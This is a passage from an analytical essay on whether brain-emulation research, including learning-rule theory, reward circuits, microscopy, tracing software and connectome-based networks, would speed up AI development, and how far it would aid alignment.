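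Researchers may do better by combining the two approaches. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organization in Seattle, described one attempt in May 2026. Denis Turcu, Stefan Mihalas and their colleagues started from MICrONS, the map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, which contains two distinct types of excitatory synapse. They suspect that the types correspond to two modes of learning, one using local information and the other global, and that a synapse can switch between them. They built a model that alternates between Hebbian learning and backpropagation during training. The team was still preparing its results for publication, so it is too early to say whether switching works better than backpropagation alone. The work is a clear example of how emulation-style data can suggest a learning rule for AI developers to try.

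### Is it cheap to copy?

The second premise is true of the idea itself, since STDP can be written in two lines, but using a rule at scale is harder. Graphics processors are fast at large batches of identical multiplications, which suits backpropagation, while the scattered local updates of rules like STDP leave much of the chip idle. Al Mubasher and Awad think this partly explains why backpropagation dominates. They call the advantage that existing chips give to methods that fit them the "hardware lottery", a phrase from the computer scientist Sara Hooker.

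Equilibrium propagation takes a lot of computation on ordinary chips. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of settling steps was about equal to the number of layers, because the nudge applied at the output has to travel back to the input. A deeper network therefore needs more steps for each update, and every step involves the whole network. This extra computation isn't worthwhile for a method that at best matches backpropagation, unless special hardware can do the settling physically.

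These costs would deter AI companies only from adopting mediocre learning rules. If somebody published a rule that let models learn the same material from a hundredth of the data, the companies would rewrite their software for it and, if necessary, design new chips.

### Would it fix what AI lacks?

In their workshop report, Fellous and colleagues argue for the third premise. Large language models have just two timescales, a long and expensive training run and then use, during which their weights stay fixed. Training them further damages what they learned before. People absorb new memories every day, mostly during sleep, with little harm to the old ones. Fellous and colleagues propose borrowing two features of the brain: dopamine-like signals that control when a network learns, and synapses that change at different speeds, some fast enough for short-term adaptation and others slow enough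 to hold lasting knowledge.

One participant, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, suggests that changes in synapses lasting minutes to hours could sustain a person's train of thought, and that language models with something similar might begin to think as people do. Another, Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, contrasts children, who learn concepts from a handful of examples, with language models, which need "essentially the entire Internet".

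The report does not test these proposals against a standard baseline. Some of the participants' complaints are also out of date. For example, Sejnowski calls language models' reasoning rudimentary, which is no longer true of the strongest ones. Developers can also get part of the benefit of long-term memory without a new learning rule by having a model write notes and look them up later.

The image tests provide little evidence for or against this premise because they measure accuracy after many passes over a fixed collection of images. Kerjan and colleagues' network went through its 1.28 million training photographs 50 times, which is very different from learning from a few examples. A learning rule could score slightly lower on ImageNet and still be much better at learning from a single stream of experience.

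The closest thing to a relevant test is e-prop, a 2020 learning rule for spiking networks with feedback loops. The standard method for training such networks stores all their activity over a stretch of time and works backward through it. With e-prop, each synapse keeps a running trace of its recent activity, and a signal from the output immediately turns that trace into a change in the synapse's strength. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, e-prop narrowed the gap with the standard method but did not close it on speech sounds, a delayed decision task and two Atari games. Nobody has used it to match an ordinary transformer at language. Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that brain-inspired rules lag furthest behind in learning across time. That is discouraging for the idea that brain research can speed up AI, because learning across time is also where studying the brain is supposed to help most.

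All of these results concern rules that people already have. The worry about spillover is mainly about one that nobody has found.

### High relative spillover, small absolute spillover

Theory could be the riskiest component and still pose little risk. Even if it accounts for nearly all of what AI gains from neuroscience, that total may be very small. In the tally of 20 deep learning innovations described earlier, the most recent one that drew heavily on neuroscience dates from 1989.

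The survey by Al Mubasher and Awad supports the same conclusion. They classify 32 combinations of network and learning method, and 23 of them use backpropagation or another method that follows or approximates the same kind of gradient. The count depends on which systems they chose to include, so it does not measure how widely people use each method. More tellingly, they find that the largest successes still cluster around backpropagation and its close relatives, even though networks vary greatly in how they compute, with recurrence, spikes and much else. Engineers have evidently been willing to borrow from the brain, but borrowing its learning rules has not been worthwhile so far.

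Zador reads the history differently, describing all of AI as a series of ideas borrowed from neuroscience and loosely translated into algorithms. His examples are neural networks, convolutional networks and reinforcement learning (learning from reward), all of which are decades old. Blake Richards of McGill University, another participant, compares brains and AI to birds and airplanes, which must both deal with lift and friction. Richards offers this as a reason for the two fields to learn from each other. It is also a reason to expect low spillover, because if credit assignment is a general problem with general solutions, engineers can find them without studying the brain.

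The objection is convincing for ordinary theoretical work, because another variant of STDP, or a better model of one type of synapse, will almost certainly not change when powerful AI arrives. It is much less convincing for the central discovery of how the cortex learns. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout. If so, a single discovery might supply most of what a developer needs. Funders therefore have reason to treat work aimed at that discovery separately from other theoretical work, unless another group, such as the company Flourish, gets there first, since emulation research would then have less left to reveal.

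### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, starts with little knowledge and runs large learning algorithms. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives and rewards. It makes food pleasant when a person is hungry and company pleasant when they are lonely, and the learning subsystem learns how to get them.

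What people loosely call reward theory covers two questions. The first is how a reward, once it arrives, changes the synapses that led to it. Research on dopamine and three-factor rules addresses this question, as does most of the work by neuroscientists interested in AI. The second is how the brain decides what deserves a reward. Byrnes argues that answers to the second question help with alignment, the problem of giving AI the motives its makers intend, and are almost unnecessary for making AI capable.

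Developers can train a capable system with any reward that is easy to compute, such as the score in a game or whether a piece of code passes its tests, because the capability comes mainly from the learning algorithm. To build a system that cares about people, they also need to know which rewards produce caring. Human brains contain a working example, since most people have some innate concern for others. Byrnes therefore hopes that neuroscientists will explain the steering subsystem well before they explain the cortex. Otherwise, people would have powerful brain-like learning algorithms before they knew how to make them kind.

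Byrnes fears that the opposite order is more likely. The cortex is fairly uniform, so a finding about one patch tends to apply elsewhere. He estimates that the steering subsystem, by contrast, has a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function, and that researchers carefully describe about ten more each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. The circuits for hunger are among the few that researchers know well, because of their connection with obesity.

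Others see some of the same promise. Zador suggests modeling alignment on the cooperative instincts of social animals, and notes that people have already harnessed such instincts by domesticating animals. In the same workshop report, Ali Minai of the University of Cincinnati hopes that knowledge of animal drives will help designers build "dogs, not wolves".

Reward theory has some use for improving AI capabilities. Fellous and colleagues propose giving AI something like pain and pleasure because they expect it to improve performance. Curiosity is also an innate drive, and a good account of it could help a system explore. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helped turn language models into popular products, works by rewarding a model for answers people approve of. But these uses need only a small part of the steering subsystem. An AI company probably wouldn't profit from learning,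 for example, which cells in the hypothalamus track loneliness.

The benefit is also uncertain, because Byrnes's picture fits an AI that learns from reward in roughly the way a brain does. He wrote in 2023 that he expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, but their progress since then makes that look less likely. If developers keep building the most powerful systems from models trained on human writing, they may have no way to use a recipe for innate kindness.

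A critic of emulation research, debating the point with Byrnes, agreed that research on reward is probably safe to publish and worth somebody's time, but thought it would fail partly because it is safe. The critic argued that the hard part of alignment is reflective stability, meaning whether a mind that can examine and rewrite itself keeps its original values. On this view, nobody can understand reflective stability without understanding how intelligence works at its core, and that understanding would also help people build more capable AI.

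Byrnes replied that people do not demand this of their descendants. Each generation leaves the world to another whose decisions it cannot predict, and hopes that good dispositions will be enough. The critic answered that we can expect our descendants to share our values because they are human, but have no such reason to expect it of a mind built from scratch. A copied reward system inside an unfamiliar learner might produce motives that no human has, so the critic has the stronger argument, though I would not call it decisive.

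The dispute over reward theory is about how much it helps alignment, and does not make the theory more dangerous to publish. A funder who mainly wants emulation does not need to settle it, because emulation requires a working steering subsystem either way. Without the right hungers, fears and attachments, a copy of a person would not behave like that person. Most of what researchers would learn by building that subsystem is of little use for making AI more capable.

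## Brain scanning instruments

Brain scanning instruments such as microscopes, gels and diamond knives look like the safest part of emulation research, because AI developers can't build them into a program as they can a learning rule. The software that traces neurons through the images needs closer examination, because it is itself machine learning. The value of the finished maps to AI developers may be quite different from that of the equipment.

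### Electron microscopy

Every complete connectome so far has come from electron microscopes, which form images with electrons instead of light. An ordinary light microscope blurs together objects less than about 250 nanometers apart, but the thinnest axons, the fibers that carry a neuron's output, are only about 50 nanometers wide.

Technicians pump fixative chemicals through the animal's blood vessels, which kills the animal and preserves the structure of its tissue. They then stain the brain with heavy metals such as osmium to make cell membranes stand out. A diamond knife cuts the brain into layers 30 to 40 nanometers thick, about a thousandth of the width of a hair. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes two ways to combine cutting with imaging. A machine can collect the slices on a tape for the microscope to image one by one, or the microscope can repeatedly image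 the top of a solid block while a blade shaves off each layer after it is imaged. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

A straight axon one millimeter long crosses about 33,000 slices, so a few torn or missing slices can interrupt the tracing. The images are also grayscale and show very little chemistry, so they reveal that a synapse exists but not which receptor molecules it contains.

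### Expansion microscopy and barcoding

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead of improving the microscope. The version closest to matching electron microscopy is LICONN, short for light-microscopy-based connectomics. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, give the recipe:

1. Fix the brain with a solution containing acrylamide, a building block of the gel, and slice it.
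2. Attach chemical anchors to the proteins and form a water-absorbing gel throughout the tissue.
3. Loosen the tissue with heat and chemicals so that the gel can pull it apart evenly, then add water. The sample grows about fourfold in each direction.
4. If desired, add antibodies that mark particular proteins, such as those found only at excitatory synapses.
5. Form a second gel to hold the sample at its new size, then a third that swells it to about 16 times its original width.
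6. Stain all the protein with a fluorescent dye and image the sample with a standard light microscope.

Swelling the tissue moves details that were 20 nanometers apart to more than 300 nanometers apart, far enough for the microscope to separate them. To check that people could follow the fibers, Tavakoli and colleagues used mice in which some neurons make a fluorescent protein. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon without seeing the fluorescence, and the path they agreed on was wrong for only one stretch.

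Neuron barcoding makes tracing easier by giving each cell a label that runs along its fibers. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* describes the method that the nonprofit E11 Bio is developing. Researchers pack genes for small protein tags into harmless viruses and deliver them to a living brain, where each neuron makes a random subset of the tags. After removing and expanding the brain, the researchers wash it with several rounds of fluorescent antibodies and record which tags light up in each fiber. If the tracing software loses an axon at a damaged spot, it can look for the same combination of tags on the other side.

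With 25 tags, each present or absent, there are 2²⁵ possible barcodes, or about 34 million. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so about 2,600 would share each barcode. Most of these would be too far apart to be confused with each other. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that only about 10 million neurons, roughly one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

Delivery is a bigger problem, because even a recent virus designed to spread through the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in the mouse hippocampus in which barcodes made automatic tracing of the labeled neurons about eight times more accurate. But a whole-brain map would need labels in nearly every neuron.

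### How long a human brain would take

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters. Tavakoli and colleagues imaged about 0.001 cubic millimeters in 6.5 hours. At that rate, a microscope running without a break could image roughly 1.3 cubic millimeters a year. Scanning a human brain would therefore take about 900,000 microscopes running for one year, or 90,000 running for ten.

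An electron microscope scan of a 500-cubic-millimeter mouse brain would contain 500 quadrillion voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, each 10 nanometers on a side. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the best machines, which scan with 91 electron beams at once, can average up to 200 million voxels per second after allowing for downtime. At that rate, one machine would take about 80 years to scan a mouse brain, and 20 machines would take about four. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take one machine about 190,000 years.

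The mouse figure is a projection, though it sometimes appears as if the scan had already been done. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) describes a US program that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. According to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), the largest finished map by number of neurons covers the 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system.

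Real projects have been slower than the projection assumes. Imaging the cubic millimeter of human cortex took 326 days, according to Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*. At that pace, one microscope would need about a million years to image a human brain, although the project used an older machine and voxels about half as large by volume.

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) calculates similar totals for other instruments. The table combines these results with the figures above.

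| Method | Basis for the speed | Microscope-years per human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope, single beam | Measured on 1 mm³ | 3.6 million |
| Electron microscope, 61 beams | Measured on about 1 mm³ | 1.05 million |
| Electron microscope, faster single beam | Projected | 333,000 |
| Electron microscope, 91 beams | Projected | 190,000 |
| LICONN | Measured on 0.001 mm³ | 900,000 |
| 24-fold expansion with light-sheet microscopes | Hypothetical combination | 373,000–545,000 |
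| 4.5-fold expansion with a lattice light-sheet microscope | Hypothetical combination | 11,000 |

LICONN's total of 900,000 microscope-years is high partly because it uses an ordinary microscope. Light-sheet microscopes illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, and one of them, the Allen Institute's ExA-SPIM, has a voxel rate about 56 times LICONN's. That rate would reduce the total to about 16,000 microscope-years, but this estimate is probably too optimistic. Collins and colleagues put ExA-SPIM's output at 50 cubic centimeters a day, which is at most 230 million voxels per second, or about 14 times LICONN's rate. The total would then be about 65,000 microscope-years.

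ExA-SPIM's voxels are also too large, at 1,000 nanometers wide and 2,500 deep. Collins and colleagues calculate that 24-fold expansion would reduce their effective size to about 42 by 104 nanometers, but tracing every neuron probably requires voxels smaller than 13 by 46. Reaching 13 nanometers would take about 77-fold expansion. The chemistry for that may exist, since *Thousandfold Expansion Microscopy* (Del Valle Batalla, 2026) describes a method for swelling samples more than a thousandfold to look at single proteins. But at 77-fold, a human brain would be about 13 meters long. Its fluorescent dye would be spread through more than 100 times the volume it occupies in LICONN, so each image might need a longer exposure, which would slow the scan.

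The lattice light-sheet method in the last row looks more practical. The microscope images the surface of the sample, then ultraviolet light dissolves that layer and exposes the next. Its developers scanned a mouse's olfactory bulb in 10 days at twofold expansion, which was too coarse to reconstruct some dendrites and synapses. If the method works as well at 4.5-fold expansion, about 1,100 microscopes costing $300,000 each could image a human brain in ten years, for about $340 million. The same job would take 19,000 of the 91-beam electron microscopes. At $4 million each, the price of the older 61-beam model, they would cost $76 billion.

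These totals don't include preparing the tissue. Collins and colleagues estimate that 200 slicing machines with wide blades would need more than 11 years to cut a human brain for electron microscopy. Expansion needs far fewer cuts, but nobody has a reliable way to cut a large brain into blocks, before or after expansion, without losing tissue at the edges. Extra rounds of staining for barcodes or other molecules also multiply the imaging time.

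### Tracing and proofreading

Software that traces neurons can mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge pieces of different neurons into one. A common tracing program, the flood-filling network, is a neural network that starts from one point inside a cell and repeatedly identifies which neighboring voxels belong to the same cell. Engineers tune it to avoid merges, which leaves many splits, so another program joins the pieces. In one LICONN sample, Tavakoli and colleagues checked the results against 99 fibers that people had traced by hand. The network left 413 splits, and automatic joining reduced them to 31.

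People have to find and fix the remaining errors. Schons reports that this proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches. E11 Bio (2024) estimated that imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopes would cost $300 million, aligning and tracing the images would cost $800 million, and proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion.

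In the human cortex sample, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for 150 million people. PATHFINDER, a newer system from Google, could reduce this work. It proposes many ways to join the fragments, and a second network with a wider view scores how plausible each result's shape is for a neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed on mouse tissue. The same speedup on a human brain would still leave a year of full-time work for 1.8 million people.

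Schons expects software to do nearly all proofreading in the coming years. On that assumption, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost a few hundred million dollars and the first human connectome about $100 billion.

### What AI developers could use

Fixatives, gels, viruses and diamond knives have no use in building AI. Faster electron microscopes might help chipmakers inspect their products, but that would speed up AI only very indirectly.

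The data systems are more useful. A human brain scan would produce about 200 billion gigabytes of raw images, and even a scan of one cubic millimeter is too large for ordinary file formats. Google Research's *TensorStore for High-Performance, Scalable Array Storage* introduces a free software library that handles such images. Google also used it to save the parameters of PaLM, one of its large language models, during training. The spillover to AI is probably tiny, though, because any company training a model that large has to save its parameters, and without TensorStore its engineers would have written or found another tool.

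The U-Net is the best example of tracing software benefiting AI more widely. It is a neural network that labels each pixel of an image using both fine detail and the wider scene. Olaf Ronneberger and two colleagues introduced it in 2015 for biomedical images, and one of their main tests was finding cell boundaries in electron microscope images of fly neurons. Developers later adapted it for the diffusion models that generate pictures, though many newer image generators use transformers instead. Connectomics gave AI researchers a useful test problem, but the underlying idea came from existing convolutional networks, and the U-Net's designers also had other medical images in mind.

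Otherwise, AI has mostly helped connectomics, rather than the reverse. Jain and Lichtman credit deep learning with making tracing, once a manual job, largely automatic. They also describe researchers sorting neurons into types with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled data. The flood-filling network is built from convolutional networks, and when Tavakoli and colleagues reused it for LICONN, they moved it from one kind of brain image to another. The most specialized parts of these systems, such as PATHFINDER's model of what a neuron should look like, are the least useful elsewhere.

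Google is a good place to look for transfer from connectomics to AI, because it has had a connectomics team for over a decade and also builds some of the most capable AI models. Its AI engineers could use the team's work without waiting for publication. A storage library is a small result given such favorable conditions, though outsiders may not know everything the company reused.

General progress in AI will probably improve tracing software whether or not emulation funders pay for it, so their grants may bring better tracing only slightly sooner. Better software can't replace the physical work of fixing, swelling and imaging tissue.

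### Cheaper tools and the data they produce

Scanning instruments have almost no direct effect on progress in brain-inspired AI. But if a better instrument makes new brain maps affordable and those maps help AI developers, part of the resulting speed-up is due to the instrument.

Suppose a mouse connectome would bring powerful AI forward by ten days if researchers finished it early enough. A grant for better gels would have a spillover of ten days if researchers would finish in time only with the gels. If they would finish too late even with the gels, or in time without them, the spillover would be zero. The gels are the same in all three cases, so examining a tool isn't enough to tell how much it speeds up AI. That depends on what researchers learn from the maps and when they finish them.

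The choice of tool also affects which data becomes cheaper to collect. Electron microscopy mainly shows how neurons are wired, while expansion microscopy can also show the molecules at each synapse. An emulation needs those molecular details to set the strengths of particular synapses, but someone looking for a general design principle may not need them. Making molecular labels cheaper therefore probably has a lower spillover ratio than making wiring diagrams cheaper.

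Funders have less control over a tool than over a dataset. A funder who pays for a scan can choose the brain region and decide who sees the results. A published method like LICONN works on microscopes that many biology laboratories already own, and those laboratories will choose which parts of the brain to map.

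## Wiring diagrams as a source of AI designs

Whether cheaper scanning speeds up AI depends on what developers can do with the maps. Researchers have searched connectomes for general principles, such as a learning rule or a useful type of circuit. They have also copied the wiring directly, building artificial networks in which unit A feeds unit B only if neuron A feeds neuron B.

### Byrnes's argument about maps of the cortex

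Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that better connectomics would help AI alignment more than AI capabilities. His reasoning about the cortex has four steps:

1. The cortex runs a large learning algorithm, and its synapses change as the animal learns.
2. A wiring map of the cortex therefore mostly records what one animal has learned, much like the trained parameters of an artificial network.
3. Trained parameters show only indirectly how the training worked.
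4. The general layout of the cortex says more about the algorithm, but neuroscientists have already described it in what Byrnes guesses are hundreds of thousands of papers.

He concludes that more maps would help only slightly in understanding how the cortex learns, which is what an AI developer would most want to know.

The two-connection network used earlier to explain backpropagation illustrates the third step. One round of training changed its weights from 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.548 and 0.83. Someone who saw only the final weights could not tell which learning rule had produced them, but they could compare possible rules if they also had the starting weights, the input and the error. A connectome provides only rough estimates of the final weights.

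The second step is less secure, because a wiring map shows the architecture as well as the parameters. A reader of a complete list of connections in a trained convolutional network would soon notice the same small set of weights repeated at every position, and that repetition is the main idea behind the design. Byrnes's fourth step partly answers this objection. Byrnes is arguing about the value of additional maps, and a reader would learn the idea from the first map and very little more from the tenth.

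Trained parameters can also be valuable without revealing anything about training. AI companies guard theirs because anybody who has them can run the model. A connectome is much less useful for running a brain, because it lacks most of the molecular detail needed to do so. Jain and Lichtman point out that chemicals such as serotonin can reconfigure a whole circuit, often without changing anything that a standard microscope detects. Someone who could add all the missing detail for a whole brain would already be close to an emulation.

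### Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem

Byrnes expects much more from maps of the steering subsystem, where he thinks hundreds of specific circuits produce the innate drives. These circuits evolved, so their wiring reflects their design more than one animal's experience. Cheap maps would also save researchers much of the labor of tracing the circuits.

Even then, researchers would have to interpret each circuit and probably run further experiments on it. Byrnes would also want the maps to show neuropeptides (a family of signaling molecules) and their receptors. Ideally they would be maps of human brains, because he suspects that the drives behind human social behavior differ even from those of chimpanzees.

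The mouse and human maps described earlier both cover pieces of cortex, so they can't test this claim. Evidence from smaller animals is mixed. The fruit fly models are encouraging because they predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits, and those behaviors are innate. The roundworm evidence is less encouraging, though the roundworm map lacks the molecular detail that Byrnes asks for.

His distinction is also hard to exploit with a scan of a whole brain, which would include the cortex along with everything else.

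### Mennen's argument about neurons

Alex Mennen has a different reason for thinking that scans would do little for AI. Evolution fitted the brain's architecture to the behavior of the neurons it had available. Artificial units behave differently, so wiring copied from a brain probably wouldn't suit them better than wiring designed by engineers. On this view, better models of neurons could help brain-inspired AI, but better scanning alone would not. Mennen was not very confident, and acknowledged overlooking another use of brain data, training AI to imitate recorded brain activity.

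Experiments that turn insect connectomes into artificial networks test Mennen's view fairly directly but are a poor test of Byrnes's. A newly hatched larva has had little time to learn, so its wiring is mostly innate, and Byrnes's argument about trained parameters hardly applies to it. Mennen's argument applies fully, because insect wiring evolved to work with insect neurons.

### What AI gained from a cubic millimeter of cortex

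MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is the best test of Byrnes's view so far. Much of the money came from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The Allen Institute's *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025) describes seven years of work by more than 150 researchers on one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex. One group recorded the neurons while the mouse watched movies and YouTube clips. Another cut the tissue into more than 25,000 slices and imaged them, and a third used machine learning to reconstruct over 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Anyone can download the results.

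The map's main surprise was that inhibitory neurons connect to other cells very selectively, whereas neuroscientists had thought they suppressed other cells fairly indiscriminately. Some of them work together to suppress many excitatory cells, while others target only particular types. This finding counts somewhat against Byrnes's fourth step, because it is an anatomical principle that apparently wasn't in any of those earlier papers.

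Benefits to AI are harder to find. The Allen Institute lists benefits for neuroscience and for research on disorders such as Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, but no new AI method. The clearest later contribution is the model by Turcu, Mihalas and their colleagues, described earlier, which alternates between two kinds of learning and is still unproven. It is an exception to Byrnes's third step because the researchers used a static map to get a hint about learning.

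This is a small result for a program named after machine intelligence. The main papers are less than two years old, though, and AI may find patterns in the map that people have missed. Jain and Lichtman hope that neural networks designed to analyze graphs will find recurring patterns of connection, and eventually learn the rules of brain wiring well enough to generate realistic artificial connectomes. Software that could do this would weaken Byrnes's argument, because it would extract the architecture from the learned detail before anyone understood the map.

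### Why experimenters rewire the network

Copying a connectome into an artificial network gives a more definite test than searching the connectome for principles. If a network with a fly's wiring does better than an ordinary network with the same number of trainable parameters, the fly's specific wiring may be responsible, or the fly network may have more units, fewer connections per unit, loops that the ordinary network lacks, or a better way of encoding the input. An engineer could copy any of those other features without a connectome.

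A rewired control separates these explanations. The experimenter picks two connections at random, say A→B and C→D, and replaces them with A→D and C→B. After millions of such swaps, every neuron still has as many inputs and outputs as before, but its partners are almost entirely random. The experimenter then trains the original and rewired networks in the same way.

If the rewired network does just as well, the specific pattern of which neurons connect to which in the fly contributed nothing. The number of connections per neuron might still have helped, but developers could use that short list of statistics without more brain maps. A network that beats a standard baseline but not its own rewired control is therefore evidence that the gain came mostly from good engineering around the connectome rather than from the wiring itself.

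### The fly network that beat a transformer at chess

Reports that a fly's wiring is about ten times as efficient as a transformer originate in *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The team used the connectome of a fruit fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, as the middle of a network. They kept it fixed and trained only the parts that feed information in and read answers out.

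The factor of ten refers to accuracy on chess puzzles, not energy or computing power. After training on 10,000 games, the network with the fly's wiring solved about 60% of the puzzles, which Yu and colleagues describe as nearly ten times better than a transformer of any size.

The input stage probably explains much of that result. It represents the board as a graph of 64 squares plus a central hub, with links for every potential move. Each link is labeled with whether the move is legal, whether it captures or defends a piece, and so on. The transformers in the comparison receive the position as a string of text and have to learn how the pieces move. Training on a hundred times as many games raised the fly network's accuracy only from 59% to 63%, as one might expect if the input stage supplied much of the useful knowledge at the start.

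Yu and colleagues did not test a rewired version of the larva's network, so the chess result can't show that the fly's wiring helped. Nor can the result from a larger version with about 2 million parameters, which outperformed a transformer of the same size. The larger version reached 91.7% using a program that searches ahead through possible moves, but a search like that could help a transformer too.

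The image tests use a slightly better control, an ordinary network whose middle layer is a fixed random projection. The fly network scored 98% on handwritten digits and 58% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. The control scored 97% and 52%. But the control has no loops, so it differs from the fly network in more than its choice of connections.

In another test, the researchers enlarged the connectome up to fivefold. They chose the new connections at random, matching only broad statistics such as how densely sensory neurons connect to internal ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 still rose steadily with size, so the extra neurons evidently didn't need real wiring to be useful.

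### Fly wiring against rewired controls

Several 2026 experiments include the comparison that the chess study lacks. The most ambitious is *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026). Cho, Kang and Kim built a network with one unit for each of the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's central nervous system and one trainable weight for each of its 25.6 million connections. They ignored the connections' real strengths and whether each one excites or inhibits.

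The researchers trained one copy to add whole numbers with totals up to 100, and tested it on additions left out of its training. A second copy learned to describe sensations on the fly's legs in a 100-word vocabulary, for example that strong pressure on one leg came before weak movement on another. It scored a point only if it matched both a scene and the same scene in reverse order to the right descriptions. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

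Other researchers chose tasks closer to what a fly does. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used an adult fly's wiring to steer a simulated fly body. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) attached the wiring to a model of the fly's eye and trained it on tasks such as distinguishing circles from stars. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained part of the visual system to detect which way an edge was moving.

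| Experiment and measure | Fly wiring | Rewired control | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues: addition, accuracy | 92.8% | 67.9% | Not tested |
| Cho and colleagues: leg sensations, accuracy | 61.6% | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Jin and colleagues: slow straight walking, angle error (lower is better) | 5.0° | 7.8° | 6.8° |
| Jin and colleagues: sharpest turn, angle error (lower is better) | 8.3° | 13.6° | 13.9° |
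| Correig-Fraga and colleagues: circles and stars, accuracy | 64% | 70% | Not tested |
| Dhiman: moving edges, error after five training steps (lower is better) | 0.516 | 0.517 | Not tested |

The results of Cho and colleagues are the strongest evidence against Mennen. They used simple units with no spikes or chemistry, yet the fly's wiring helped on two tasks that no fly performs. On the language task, the fly's wiring scored 71.4% and the best of 20 different rewired networks scored 58.9%, so one unusually weak control cannot explain the gap.

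An engineer might still be able to get the same benefit without a map. In the fly, about 30% of connections have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with only about 0.5% in the rewired networks. If these two-way connections explain the advantage, engineers need to know only their proportion, which they can build into a random network. Cho and colleagues suggest controls that preserve two-way connections, or the grouping of neurons into communities, but have not yet run them.

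Steering a fly's body is the most favorable test of the fly's wiring, which evolved for that job. On this task, the network built from that wiring beat both the rewired control and an ordinary network with more parameters. Some of its advantage over the rewired control could have come from connection strengths, which only the fly network had, but a version without them still beat every network that did not use the connectome. Ordinary networks can evidently do the task too, though, since all the networks began by imitating an expert controller that was itself an ordinary network.

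In the vision experiment, by contrast, Correig-Fraga and colleagues found that random rewiring improved accuracy when connections could run any distance across the brain. Long connections spread a signal to nearly every neuron within two steps. An animal needs extra material and energy to grow and power them, but in a program a long connection takes almost no more resources than a short one. The random networks still did better after the researchers deleted connections until the total length matched the fly's. The fly's wiring did better only against controls that also kept its mix of short and long connections.

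This supports a broader version of Mennen's argument, that evolution fitted the wiring to the constraints of a body as well as to the behavior of neurons. The setup may also have favored the random networks, because it gave signals only three steps to get from the eye to the output. Cho and colleagues allowed 64 steps for each sum, so the slower spread of activity in the fly's wiring would have mattered less there.

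Dhiman found that the fly's wiring had no advantage over a random network when both started from the same random values. In an earlier comparison, the fly network's error after five training steps was 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the random network, but both had started from values taken from a network already trained with the fly's wiring. Dhiman tried at most ten training steps, too few to show what either network could eventually learn. The stricter rewired control also left at least two-thirds of the fly's connections in place, whereas Cho and colleagues left less than 1%.

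Earlier evidence was similarly mixed. Cho and colleagues cite a study in which small pieces of the fly connectome generally performed about as well as random networks but were more robust to the loss of neurons.

### Tuning can favor the real wiring

A connectome doesn't specify how excitable each neuron is or how quickly its synapses change, so modelers have to choose these settings. They often adjust them until the real wiring works and then use the same settings for the rewired control, which can make the comparison unfair. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, measures how much this affects the results.

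Suppose the real wiring and a control wiring are equally good. Each scores 90% with a random half of the possible settings and 50% with the other half, and the settings that suit one are unrelated to those that suit the other. If a modeler keeps only the settings at which the real wiring scores 90%, the control will average 70%. The real wiring then appears to win by 20 points, although tuning each one separately would bring both to 90%.

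In a model of the fly's visual system, Liu found that a mirror image of the real wiring can do the task almost as well as the original. But when the mirror image used settings taken from the original, it did worse than a spatially scrambled version in all 50 of the trained networks Liu examined.

Some of the same doubt applies to the experiments in the table. Cho and colleagues, for example, used the same training settings for the fly's wiring and the rewired networks. Tuning each separately might narrow the difference in performance, though the 25-point gap on addition would probably not disappear.

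Separate tuning doesn't always settle the question either. In a model of the mushroom body, where flies learn which odors to seek or avoid, Liu compared the real output wiring with a version that shuffled connections between cell types. The real wiring scored 9 percentage points higher, even when each version had its own best settings. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from real flies, the real wiring scored 9 points lower. At the most realistic setting, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all, so the model must be missing something.

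That result is close to what Mennen's argument predicts. The wiring stayed the same, the properties of the neurons changed, and the advantage reversed.

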